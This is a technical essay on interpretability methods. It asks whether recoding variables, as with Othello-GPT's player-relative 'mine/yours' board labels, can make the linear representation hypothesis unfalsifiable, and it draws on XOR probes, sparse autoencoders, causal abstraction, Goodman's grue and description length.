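Marks's post makes it more surprising that the network didn't use one. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it may also linearly represent their XOR, even with no obvious use for it. Marks thought this absurd and set out to refute it. He took true and false statements about city locations, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B.

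The probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and the XOR of the two. They could do the same with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The XOR probes were perfect or very nearly perfect in every case tested.

The model evidently learned to represent XOR linearly during training. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the separate words, but the XOR probe did no better than the 75% that a line can achieve by getting three of the four corners right. His datasets were small, and some of the control scores were below 50%, which he attributed to dependence between the training and test examples.

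A linear probe can read an XOR if the network has already computed a related combination. With a and b equal to 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2 × (a AND b)

Suppose a neuron responds only when a and b are both true (perhaps the first name is "Michael" and the last name is "Jordan") and writes its result along a separate direction. The right-hand side is then a weighted sum of three stored values. Marks thought his probes were most likely pooling faint signals from many such features, though he found it odd that features correlated with "Alice and not" would exist.

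If networks always stored XORs this way, a linear probe should have been able to decode black and white in Othello-GPT, because r and p are both linearly decodable. The probe's failure is therefore a counterexample to the universal claim. Shah had not made that claim, and had told Marks that he did not expect the pattern to hold for arbitrary features.

A mathematical argument in the comments rules out the strongest version, in which a network stores the XOR of every group of features. For n independent features, this would take at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions, so 512 dimensions could not hold all the combinations of 19 features. But Othello-GPT would have needed only 64 extra combinations, one per square, so lack of space doesn't explain why they are missing.

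The other replies suggest that the effect varies between models:

- One commenter tried to reproduce it in another language model by combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, depending on the layer. The commenter had low confidence in the result.
- Another found that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.
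- In a test with small random networks, XORs became readable only when the input repeated the same features many times over.

There are also several proposals for why XORs appear. Shah thinks some are useful to the model and the rest are by-products of other computations, which should become fainter as more features are combined. One commenter suggested that the model computes a feature slightly differently depending on which others are present, for instance because they compete for the same attention heads. Any such systematic difference would be enough for a probe to detect the XOR. Another commenter later argued from a toy model that circuits for one logical operation tend to make all the others linearly readable too.

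These proposals may explain why Othello-GPT is different. To produce a readable XOR of r and p, the network would have to compute something about a square differently on Black's turns than on White's. That would be of little use, because the same moves stay legal if you swap the colour of every disc and the player to move. A network that handles both players' turns with the same circuits would not produce such a difference, even by accident. This is an inference, and nobody in the discussion tested it on Othello.

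Marks also noted that the XOR directions were much weaker than those for the basic features. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most), while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards, though a probe could still find it. If researchers working with a model like LLaMA-2-13B redefined a label by combining it with an irrelevant word in the prompt, a linear probe might therefore read the new label almost perfectly even if the model did not use it.

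## Finding a better variable

A linear probe can read variables that a network doesn't use, so high accuracy on a new set of labels is weaker evidence if the researcher tried many sets to get it. Some ways of choosing a recoding allow many more tries than others.

### Looking inside the network

Nanda reached the player-relative coding by studying single neurons. He took the first 30 moves of one game and changed the last one so that a square he calls C0 (he numbers from 0) went from legal to illegal. He ran the network on both versions, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one to see which would restore the network's high score for C0. Testing all roughly 16,000 neurons would have taken too long, so he tried those whose activations differed most between the runs. Copying just neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the lost score.

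To find out what this neuron responds to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and picked the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where the neuron was most active. In some of them D1 was black and E2 white, and in others the reverse. Within a game the neuron tended to be active on every other move, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. He averaged the 30 boards in three ways: by whether each square was occupied, by its colour, and by its colour with the sign reversed on every other move. The third average showed clearly that D1 always held one of the opponent's discs and E2 one of the mover's. If C0 is empty, this arrangement makes C0 a legal move, because a disc there traps the opponent's disc between two of the mover's.

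A few other neurons also made sense only with the signs reversed. Nanda had meant to examine more of them but went straight to training separate probes for odd and even moves. At that point he was thinking of the "next" and "previous" player, and Olah later suggested "mine" and "theirs". Nanda had also missed an earlier clue, that some attention heads attended only to every other move, counting back from the latest.

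He never fully explained the neuron. Its input weights matched his probe's directions for "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine", and the probe's directions accounted for 64% of the input weights. But the neuron also slightly raised the network's score for D1, which can't be a legal move if a disc is already there. Nearly all of the neuron's highest activations came from positions with the diagonal pattern, but the pattern was also present in many positions where the activation was negative.

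Nanda's clue came from one neuron and concerned three squares on one diagonal, so a coincidence would have been very unlikely to lead to near-perfect probes for all 64 squares. He did choose the game, the move to change, the neuron and the three averages, and with thousands of neurons available, he could have found some tidy pattern by luck. But he didn't choose any of these for their effect on a probe's accuracy.

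### Using the symmetry of the task

Nanda could have reached the same variable from the rules alone. As he noted afterwards, Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. (He adds that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go.) The four central discs are enough to show this:

| D4 and E5 | D5 and E4 | To move | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | white | Black | C5, D6, E3, F4 |
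| white | black | White | C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| black | white | White | C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| white | black | Black | C4, D3, E6, F5 |

In standard notation, the fourth line of the table is the real starting position. The first line is the same position with the board's rows numbered from the opposite edge, as in the earlier example of a game that opens on C5. The second and third lines never start a game, but the rules still determine their legal moves. Swapping only the colours or only the turn changes the legal moves, while swapping both leaves them the same. The four lines therefore reduce to two cases in player-relative terms, with D4 and E5 "mine" in the first two lines and "yours" in the last two.

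The same holds for any position. Write s for the list of disc colours on the whole board, p for the turn variable and L(s, p) for the set of legal moves. The symmetry is

L(s, p) = L(−s, −p)

If White is to move, so that p = −1, applying the swap gives L(s, −1) = L(−s, +1). If Black is to move, no swap is needed. Both cases fit a single formula:

L(s, p) = L(p × s, +1)

The legal moves therefore depend only on p × s, which is the list of player-relative labels r.

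Storing r doesn't reduce the amount of information the network holds. Every move adds one disc, so in a game without passes the number of discs determines whose turn it is. So anyone who has the full board in either coding can count the discs and work out the other coding.

Using r reduces the computation the network needs. For C0 to be legal along the diagonal in Nanda's example, D1 has to be "yours" and E2 "mine", and one neuron can detect that combination. In absolute coding, the network has to detect two combinations: white on D1 and black on E2 with Black to move, or the reverse with White to move. These are exact opposites, and a neuron that applies one threshold to a weighted sum can't respond to both without also responding to others. The network would need two neurons for each such pattern, or an earlier step that multiplies colour by turn.

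Player-relative coding also has a drawback. Cao and colleagues point out that the labels are relative to a player who changes with every move, so each disc that doesn't flip switches between "mine" and "yours". A flipped disc keeps its label, because its owner and the viewpoint change together. A program that updated a stored board after each move would therefore have to relabel most of the discs every time. A transformer has no old board to relabel because, as Nanda explains, it has to compute the board at every point in the game in parallel.

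The symmetry argument leaves a researcher little freedom in choosing the variable, since the rules fix the symmetry before anyone looks at an activation. It applies only to changes that leave the answer the same. Rotating the board also rotates the legal moves, for example, so the network can't ignore the board's orientation. The argument also identifies a variable that is sufficient for the output without showing that the network stores it. A network could represent pieces as black or white until its last few layers and multiply by the turn there. Nanda made the argument only after his probes had worked, so it explains the Othello result but didn't predict it.

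### Deriving the variable from theory

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out what the network should encode before they probed it. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens.

The obvious variable to probe for is the current hidden state, but the tokens usually leave it uncertain. The best an observer can do is keep a probability for each state, called the belief state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every token. If bᵢ is the probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j, the new probability of state j is

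bⱼ′ = Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢ Tᵢₖ(x)

With three hidden states, a belief state is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each sequence of tokens leads to one point. For the Mess3 process, the points form a fractal, and the transition probabilities determine its exact shape.

Shai and colleagues recorded the activations at every position for every input and fit a linear map from the final residual stream to the predicted points. The map reproduced the fractal closely. They also linked this geometry in the activations to lower prediction error.

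The researchers fitted the linear map to the data, but they couldn't adjust its targets, because the theory assigns a point to every sequence. The main weakness is that in many such processes the last few tokens largely determine the belief state. A linear map from a record of recent tokens might then give a blurred version of the same picture, so a comparison with an untrained network matters here as much as it did for Othello.

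Later work extended the theory to how the network computes what it encodes. According to Cao and colleagues, Piotrowski and colleagues showed in 2025 that the attention layers build the belief state by adding a small correction for each earlier token. Researchers can therefore check the computation as well as the geometry, since a network could arrive at the right geometry in its last layer in some other way.

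For Othello-GPT, the theory would have been less help. The moves determine the board, so the belief state puts all its probability on one position. Written as a list of probabilities, it would need a separate coordinate for every possible position, far more than the 512 dimensions available. The theory does imply that the network should distinguish games whose possible continuations differ, but this can't decide between absolute and player-relative coding. Each can be worked out from the other, so both distinguish the same games. The method also requires knowing the process that generated the data, which researchers know for synthetic sequences but not for ordinary text.

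### Letting an autoencoder propose features

When researchers have no theory of the data, they can let an unsupervised method suggest the variables. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, each fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 measures how active feature i is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once. It uses no boards or labels, so if the autoencoder learned features for "mine" and "yours", that would be evidence for the recoding that did not depend on the researcher's choice of labels.

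He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on their own small Othello network, with six layers and 128 dimensions. They report that it found all the types of feature known from probing, with features for the state of the board mostly in the middle layers. Some features were more specific than any probe label, such as one for a move on a particular square that flips the disc to its right. But finding every type is a much weaker result than finding every feature, since a feature for a single square would be enough to count as finding a type.

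In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT. They scored them in two ways, both based on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often a feature is right when it is active) and recall (how many of the relevant cases it catches). "Coverage" finds the single feature that best detects each combination of square and colour, and averages the F1 scores. "Reconstruction" takes all the features that are at least 95% precise for some square and colour, and measures how well they rebuild the board together. The table shows the best result for each method.

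| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features rebuild the board almost as well as the probes do, but single features rarely correspond to single discs. Karvonen and colleagues note that a feature for a common arrangement of several discs would be precise for each disc but miss most of the other board positions where that disc appears. The penalty on activity encourages such features, because one active feature for a whole arrangement is penalized less than several for its parts.

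The coverage figures are probably too low. Cao and colleagues, who used the same scoring suite, point out that the suite divides by 192 properties when only 128 can score, which caps coverage at 0.667. If Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoder scores have the same divisor, 0.52 becomes 0.78 and 0.27 becomes 0.41. The second figure is then about what an always-active feature would get, which is plausible for a network with random weights. The probe's 0.99 is above the cap, so it must come from a different calculation.

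Karvonen and colleagues also write that interpretable features are typically relative to the player whose turn it is, in line with Nanda and colleagues' result. So player-relative features did appear without anyone specifying them in advance. However, Karvonen and colleagues base this on inspecting features and give no count. The scores in the table can't confirm it either, because they come only from positions in which White was about to move, a restriction chosen to avoid complications from the changing viewpoint. In those positions "white" and "mine" are the same label, so the scores would be identical under either coding.

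Cao and colleagues' results are more informative on this point. They compared eight kinds of autoencoder, each with roughly 180 to 260 of its 8,192 features active at a time, and scored them on the labels "mine", "theirs" and "blank". Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. They don't say they used only one player's turns. If they included both players' turns, a feature for "black on D5" would be right about "mine on D5" only about half the time, far short of the required 95%.

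A feature that is active only when D5 is black *and* Black is to move would still qualify, and a matching feature for White could cover the other half of the positions. Good reconstruction doesn't require one feature that works for both players. Coverage is a better test, because a feature that detects only half of the cases can't score above 0.67, even with no false positives. Cao and colleagues' best coverage was about 0.5, or 0.75 after correcting the divisor. The corrected figure suggests that at least some features work on both players' turns, though the margin is small.

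An autoencoder's training can't be biased towards a favoured label, but a researcher has to name the features it finds. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for features that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that it can't be flipped for the rest of the game. They found candidates, mostly in the second to fourth layers. But the results varied between random seeds, and they concede that the features may respond to simpler things, such as discs on edges and in corners. Karvonen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions about which properties to look for. Among thousands of features, there is likely to be a reasonable match for almost any property, so their scores for a network with random weights are a necessary baseline.

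### Trying many label sets

The weakest method is to train probes on many sets of labels and keep the set with the highest accuracy, partly because a set can score well by luck. If a researcher tests 1,000 yes-or-no labels unrelated to the activations, each on 100 independent positions, each label should score about 50%, but the best will typically reach about 66%. With 10,000 positions the best would score under 52%, so a large test set mostly removes the effect of luck. However, positions from the same game resemble each other, so the number of games is a safer measure of the test's effective size.

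More data doesn't help when a label is easy to decode for an uninteresting reason. In Othello, replacing "black" and "white" with "occupied" would raise a linear probe's accuracy to nearly 100%, but it would discard the colours the researcher wanted to explain. In a language model like the one Marks studied, probes can decode combinations of unrelated features almost perfectly, so a wide enough search would produce many successful recodings without showing which one the model uses.

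A researcher who searches this way should keep a record of:

- every label set tried, including those that failed
- the layers, probe types and training settings tried with each one
- the rule for choosing the winner, written down before the results came in
- the winner's accuracy on games that played no part in the choice
- the best score from the same search on a network with random weights
- whether the original variable can be recovered from the new one and the context

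Cao and colleagues' paper gives an example of such a record, although they were choosing between autoencoders rather than labels. They started with 516 trained autoencoders and merged repeats with different seeds, which left 257 configurations. They state the formula they used to pick the best configuration of each kind. They then averaged the number of active features across those winners and, for the final comparison, used the configuration of each kind closest to that average, regardless of its score.

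They also measured chance performance instead of assuming it. The probe was meant to detect illegal moves, so they tested how well it could distinguish two legal moves from the same position. It scored 0.4875, where 0.5 is guessing. They warn that repeating their analysis with a new random seed would not count as a replication, because every seed draws its games from the same small part of the file.

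## When redefinition makes the hypothesis empty

A record of every label set tried shows how long a researcher searched, but some variables that a linear probe can read need no search. A researcher can choose any direction w in a network's activation space, even a random one, and define v as +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative, where x is the activation vector. A linear probe with weights w reads v perfectly, because v is the sign of the probe's own output. This works for Othello-GPT, for any language model, and for copies of them with random weights. If researchers may replace a variable that fails with any other they choose, the linear representation hypothesis is true of every network, and no experiment could count against it.

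### A variable that every network encodes

Even if v is a fact about the network, it is also a function of the input, like the colour of a disc, because a network with fixed weights turns each input into exactly one activation vector. For Othello-GPT, one could in principle define v without mentioning the network, by listing the games with a plus or minus sign beside each.

Nor does it help to insist that the original variable be recoverable from the new one and the context. Let s be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white, and define a context c = s × v. Since v × v = 1, it follows that

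v = s × c and s = v × c

So v is the disc's colour recoded by the context c, just as the player-relative label r is the colour recoded by the turn variable p. Computing c requires already knowing the disc's colour, but the definition of a recoding allows the context to be arbitrarily complicated.

The argument applies to both the weak and strong forms of the hypothesis. The weak form is that some features are linear, and v is a linear feature. The strong form is that all features are linear, which becomes true by definition if researchers stop calling a variable a feature once a linear probe fails to read it.

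Testing on held-out data can't reveal the problem. Such a test checks whether a rule fitted to some examples also works on new ones, but here nobody fitted a rule. Because v is defined as w·x for new games too, the probe will be correct on every unseen game.

The usual control, a network with random weights, could make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher computes v from the trained network, then trains a linear probe to predict those values from the random network's activations. The probe will probably score below 100%, and the gap will look like evidence that the trained network learned something.

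### Free choices that held-out data catches

Fitting a recoding to the labels is a different mistake and is easier to detect. Suppose a probe's output is unrelated to the colour of the disc on D5. A researcher knows that a code can reverse depending on whose turn it is, so for each move number they keep or reverse the probe's answers, whichever makes more of them correct.

If there are n games for a given move number and the probe is right in k of them, the researcher's choice turns an accuracy of k/n into the larger of k/n and (n − k)/n. By chance, k differs from n/2 by about 0.4√n on average. The apparent accuracy is therefore about

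50% + 40%/√n

Choosing whichever of the two signs fits better gives an average accuracy of 58% on 25 games and 51.3% on 1,000. With a single game it is 100%, because one of the two signs always fits. On new games the accuracy drops to 50%, because the chosen signs only fit noise.

The average inflation depends on the number of games used to make each choice, not on the number of choices. A researcher who picked a separate sign for each of the 64 squares at each of 59 move numbers would make 3,776 choices, but with 1,000 games for each choice, the average inflation would still be only 1.3 points.

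The Othello result is far outside this range. Nanda and colleagues also fitted no signs, because their odd/even rule fixed all 59 in advance. Even if they had fitted the signs to the data, finding strict alternation would have been striking, since 59 fair coin tosses have only a 2 in 2⁵⁹ chance of alternating throughout.

A fitted sign is a guess about what the network will do on games the researcher hasn't looked at, so those games can show that the guess is wrong. No game can contradict the variable v, so no amount of data could refute the claim that a network encodes it.

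### Moving the multiplication into the label

The player-relative coding is much less arbitrary than v, but one can still ask whether it removed the nonlinearity or only put it somewhere else. Setting empty squares aside, a linear probe with weights w is right about "mine" or "yours" when w·x has the same sign as s × p. In other words, it is right when

s × p × (w·x) > 0

A second reader keeps the labels black and white, uses the same w, and multiplies the probe's output by the turn, p. It is right when p × (w·x) has the same sign as s. This is the same inequality as for the first reader, so the two are right and wrong about exactly the same discs. The only difference is that the first description puts the multiplication in the label, which leaves the probe linear, while the second puts it in the probe.

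Accuracy can't settle whether the board's representation is "really" linear, but people can still disagree about other things, such as where the turn comes from. In the player-relative experiment, the researchers computed the turn from the move number and built it into the labels. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe received only activations, so if it recovered colour by multiplying "mine or yours" by the turn, it had to get both from them. Its success is therefore some evidence that the network represents the turn in readable form. The linear probe could read "mine" just as well in a network with no trace of whose turn it was, so its success doesn't show that the turn is represented.

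It also matters how much of the answer the researcher supplies. A single square can't settle this, because neither ownership nor the turn alone reveals much about the disc's colour. One could therefore claim that the network encodes the turn and the researcher supplied the ownership. But an average position has about 34 discs, and a single value of p converts all their ownership labels to colours. One bit can't specify 34 colours, so nearly all the information must come from the activations. In the trivial recoding, by contrast, the context c needs a separate value for every disc, which is as much information as the colours themselves.

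This check cannot be used for a task with one yes-or-no label per input, such as whether a sentence is true. A one-bit context can contain the entire answer in such a task, so the context alone could account for a successful recoding.

The two descriptions also suggest different things about the later layers, which might use ownership directly or might first multiply it by the turn to get colour and then use that. Which of these the network does is a factual question that we can't settle by choosing a label.

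### The same freedom on the activation side

Recoding adjusts the label to fit the activations, but one can also keep the label and adjust the activations instead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines what happens when there is no limit on how the activations can be adjusted.

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers choose an intermediate variable in the algorithm and look for its counterpart in the network. They use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts the activation vector into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and convert both activation vectors with φ. Then they replace the base's value of the variable with the source's, convert the result back, and let the network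 finish. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The share of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This looks like a stricter test than probing, because it checks outputs. But researchers train φ to make the swaps succeed, and Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm. The proof rests on five assumptions:

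- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps can be fitted into the network's layers in the right order
- the network solves the task

The conclusion depends largely on the second assumption, because if every input has its own activation vector, φ can act as an enormous lookup table. It can distinguish swaps by the inputs involved and map the result of each one to an activation vector that produces the required answer. The match then gives no information about how the network normally computes that answer.

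The researchers came close to this extreme with maps they could train. One network received two pairs of short lists of numbers and had to determine whether the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match to the natural algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network keeps the intermediate results. With a flexible nonlinear map, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map also passed more than 80% of swaps in a network with random weights.

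They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A nonlinear map perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with an algorithm for this task. It also aligned the two smallest trained models with the algorithm, even though they can't do the task.

However, one algorithm for the equality task, in which the network copies the first list and uses it later, stayed at around 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. The language-model maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this failure, so how much the test data differs from the training data matters a great deal.

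They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps assumes in advance how networks store information, but if any map is allowed, an analyst can find whatever they look for. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored near 100% throughout. The researchers take this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps here, but admit that they can't justify the preference formally.

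In the Othello debate, the same problem arises with the label. Requiring a linear probe limits what researchers may do to the activations but not what they may do to the label. They can apply the same multiplication to either one, so the requirement has content only if the choice of variable is also restricted.

Even a linear map and a fixed variable may not be enough to keep the hypothesis from being empty. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes linear maps that pass the swapping test by connecting two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. The network itself never uses the first direction to control the second.

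Suppose a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject in a coordinate g that has no effect on the verb, and stores whether the subject is singular or plural in a coordinate n that does. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let negative n lead to "is" and positive n to "are". Now define the alignment map

z₁ = g

z₂ = n − g

The map is linear and reversible, since n = z₁ + z₂. In "The man next to the counter", g = −1 and n = −1. If a researcher replaces its z₁ with the value from a sentence about a woman, converting back gives g = +1 and n = +1, so the model continues with "are". The researcher could then conclude that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", even though the connection exists only in the map.

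Sutter and colleagues trained a map that produced this absurd effect in the language model Pythia-1b. They also found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves over 99% of two-digit additions. The hypothesis was a sensible one, that the model keeps a variable for carrying a one. A successful swap would insert the carry value from 18 + 11, which doesn't need a carry, into 27 + 64, which does, and change the answer from 91 to 81.

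Maps that only rotate the activations couldn't achieve this consistently, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Yet deleting the two dimensions it found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% (±0.13 points). The researchers could also use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten. They warn that models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, and that the model may still represent the carry nonlinearly. Even so, the successful swaps were poor evidence for the carry variable.

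Such a coincidence is less likely in the Othello edits, because Nanda and colleagues fitted their directions to the board without using the network's outputs. If a direction identified ownership but changed the network's predicted legal moves only by accident, the accident would have to produce the correct change for square after square.

### Whether a precise definition helps

Lee and colleagues want a stricter wording of the hypothesis to prevent what they call "post hoc redefinition of features", since defenders of the weak form can always exclude a feature that failed.

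Recoding goes further than this, because it replaces the variable that failed with another one. In Othello, the recoding protected the strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form didn't depend on it, because linear probes could already tell empty squares from occupied ones.

Their definition fixes the model, the location and the inputs, and requires some Wx + b to predict the feature's value y within a stated tolerance, under an error measure the researcher chooses. A separate clause on use requires a specified intervention on the representation to produce "the corresponding counterfactual change" in the model's output.

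Suppose we apply this definition to the middle layers of Othello-GPT, measure error as the share of wrong answers, and set the tolerance at 5%. The error is about 25% when y is black, white or empty, so the claim is false, but it falls to about 1% when y is mine, yours or empty, which makes the claim true. The definition allows this change because y can be any function of the input. But changing y produces a second claim, and the first is still refuted.

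That improves on the usual wording, and it could have helped Lee and colleagues' own survey. Their table of evidence gives "Board state of Othello" as the feature that Nanda and colleagues found to be linear. By their definition, this entry is incomplete, because the board state meets the definition under one coding but not the other.

The definition also gives surprising results for the weekdays, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle and which the survey counts among the evidence against the strong form. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, a linear probe with one row of weights per day can identify each one, because each day's point lies furthest out in its own direction. "Day of the week" is therefore linearly represented if each answer is scored as right or wrong. It isn't if the days are numbered from 1 to 7 and errors are measured by squared distance,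 because no weighted sum increases steadily all the way around a circle. Without any change to the activations, it becomes linearly represented again if each day is replaced by its two coordinates on the circle.

The variable v still passes, because setting W to w and b to zero gives no errors, so v meets any tolerance in any network. The clause about use might exclude v, but only if the researcher has to say beforehand what the "corresponding" change in the output would be. For "E6 is mine", the researcher can work out that change from the rules of Othello. Nobody knows what the change should be for a random direction, so a researcher who was free to wait for the result could accept whatever change occurred.

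The definition turns each recoding into a separate testable claim but gives no way to tell which claims are worth testing. It also leaves no general hypothesis, only a collection of results about particular features in particular places. Lee and colleagues accept this, and argue that whether "the" hypothesis is true is not a well-defined question. They object that many researchers write as if it had been answered. Among the papers they classify, more than three times as many use the hypothesis to justify linear methods as offer examples that support it.

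Smith limited the choice of feature by requiring it to have a role in the network. In the comments under his essay, he explained that he meant a direction with a specific function in the model, and that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of such directions would be evidence against the strong hypothesis. On this reading, a random direction doesn't qualify, but "mine" does if later layers use it. He warned that a vaguer definition of "feature", without this requirement, could rescue the hypothesis. He also suspected that one could force the circular features into the strong form by adding enough "epicycles", the extra circles ancient astronomers used to make their model of the planets fit observations.

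### Distance, grue and the weather

Perhaps some variables are more natural than others, and v is too contrived to count as a feature. However, "natural" is harder to define than it seems.

Nanda and colleagues' example of a neuron that represents the squared distance between two bodies involves only a mild redefinition. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2 units, a linear fit on squared distance captures over 99% of the variation in distance. Either variable can also be used to tell whether the bodies are more than a certain distance apart, with the threshold adjusted to match. Replacing "black" with "mine" is a much larger change, because the two labels are almost uncorrelated.

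The example also appeals to Newton's law to make squared distance look natural, but the law doesn't settle the matter. The gravitational force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance d is

F = G m₁ m₂ / d²

A network that works with weighted sums would still have to divide by the squared distance and multiply the masses. Taking logarithms gives

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log d

This is a single weighted sum, so the logarithm of distance might suit the network better than either of the other two. Plain distance might be more useful to a network that had to predict travel times at constant speed. The natural variable depends on the calculation as well as the subject.

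The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a better-known puzzle about natural variables in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so past observations seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

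"Mine" has the same form as "grue". A disc is mine if it is black and the move number is odd, or white and the move number is even. Goodman argued that "grue" can't be called artificial just because its definition mentions time, since which definitions mention time depends on which terms you start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the time and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before the time and bleen otherwise. Likewise, someone who started with "mine" and "yours" would define a disc as black if it is mine on an odd move or yours on an even one. That definition, s = r × p, is exactly as complicated as r = s × p.

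Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, meaning those with a record of successful use in past predictions. That favours "green" over "grue". It would also favour "black" over "mine" for a spectator describing a board, but a network trained on move sequences does not share that human history of use. Nanda and colleagues similarly warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model.

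Nobody has yet seen an emerald from after Goodman's deadline, but the Othello games contain plenty of odd and even moves, so both labels are known for every position. A real "grue" problem arises when a player has to pass. "Black on odd moves" and "belongs to the player to move" agree in every position before the first pass and disagree afterwards, so the earlier positions cannot show which of the two a direction follows.

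In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller used redefined weather predicates to show that the number of mistakes in a description depends on the choice of variables. In his example, the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The table compares two false reports in both vocabularies.

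| | Hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes, yes, yes | – | yes, yes, yes | – |
| First report | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Second report | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Which of the two reports is closer to the truth depends on the vocabulary. Both vocabularies can express the same things, and the definitions are again symmetrical, since "rainy" can be defined as "hot exactly when Minnesotan".

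"Minnesotan" is built from "hot" and "rainy" in the same way as "mine" is built from "black" and "Black to move", and the same reversal can happen in Othello. Suppose two records of a position with 34 discs are both wrong about whose turn it is. The first labels every disc correctly as "mine" or "yours", so it contains one mistake in player-relative terms. In absolute terms it contains 35, because the wrong turn reverses the colour of every disc. The second record has every colour right, so it contains one mistake in absolute terms and 35 in player-relative terms.

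Counting mistakes can't show which record is better, but the legal moves can. They depend only on the player-relative labels, so the first record gives exactly the right moves and the second gives those of the wrong player. Othello-GPT's task therefore treats the two vocabularies differently even though logic doesn't. (The reversal needs a mistake about the turn, so it doesn't affect the probe accuracies, for which the researchers knew the correct turn.)

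### Description length

Another way to judge a redefinition is to ask whether it shortens the total description of the data. Under the minimum description length principle, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, including both the rule and the corrections for everything the rule gets wrong. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* mentions probes based on this idea as one of several attempts to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues write that the debate "was never solved". The principle can also be used to count the bits that a recoding adds to the description.

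Correcting a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability e takes about

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. Suppose a linear probe finds all the empty squares. At 75% overall accuracy with absolute coding, it gets the colour wrong for about 47% of discs. The corrections then cost almost a full bit per disc, or about 34 bits for an average position. At 99% accuracy with player-relative coding, it gets about 2% of discs wrong and the corrections cost about 5 bits. The recoding therefore saves roughly 29 bits per position, or 29,000 over a thousand positions.

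This recoding adds very little to the rule by comparison. Even listing a sign for each of the 59 move numbers would take only 59 bits, once. The trivial recoding needs its context c specified separately for every disc in every position, which takes about 34 bits per position and cancels the entire benefit.

If we ignore the board and declare v to be the feature, we need no corrections. But v is then complicated to define, because computing it from the moves normally means running the network up to the chosen layer. Othello-GPT's eight layers contain about 25 million weights in total (12 × 512² per layer, by the standard count). By contrast, we can define "mine" with only the rules of Othello and a way of telling whose turn it is.

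Description length therefore separates "mine" from the contrived variables by a wide margin, but it can't be used to choose between "mine" and "black". As the inequality for the two readers showed, both accounts contain the same direction, the same errors and one multiplication by the turn. The multiplication adds about the same length whether it is in the definition of the label or the definition of the probe.

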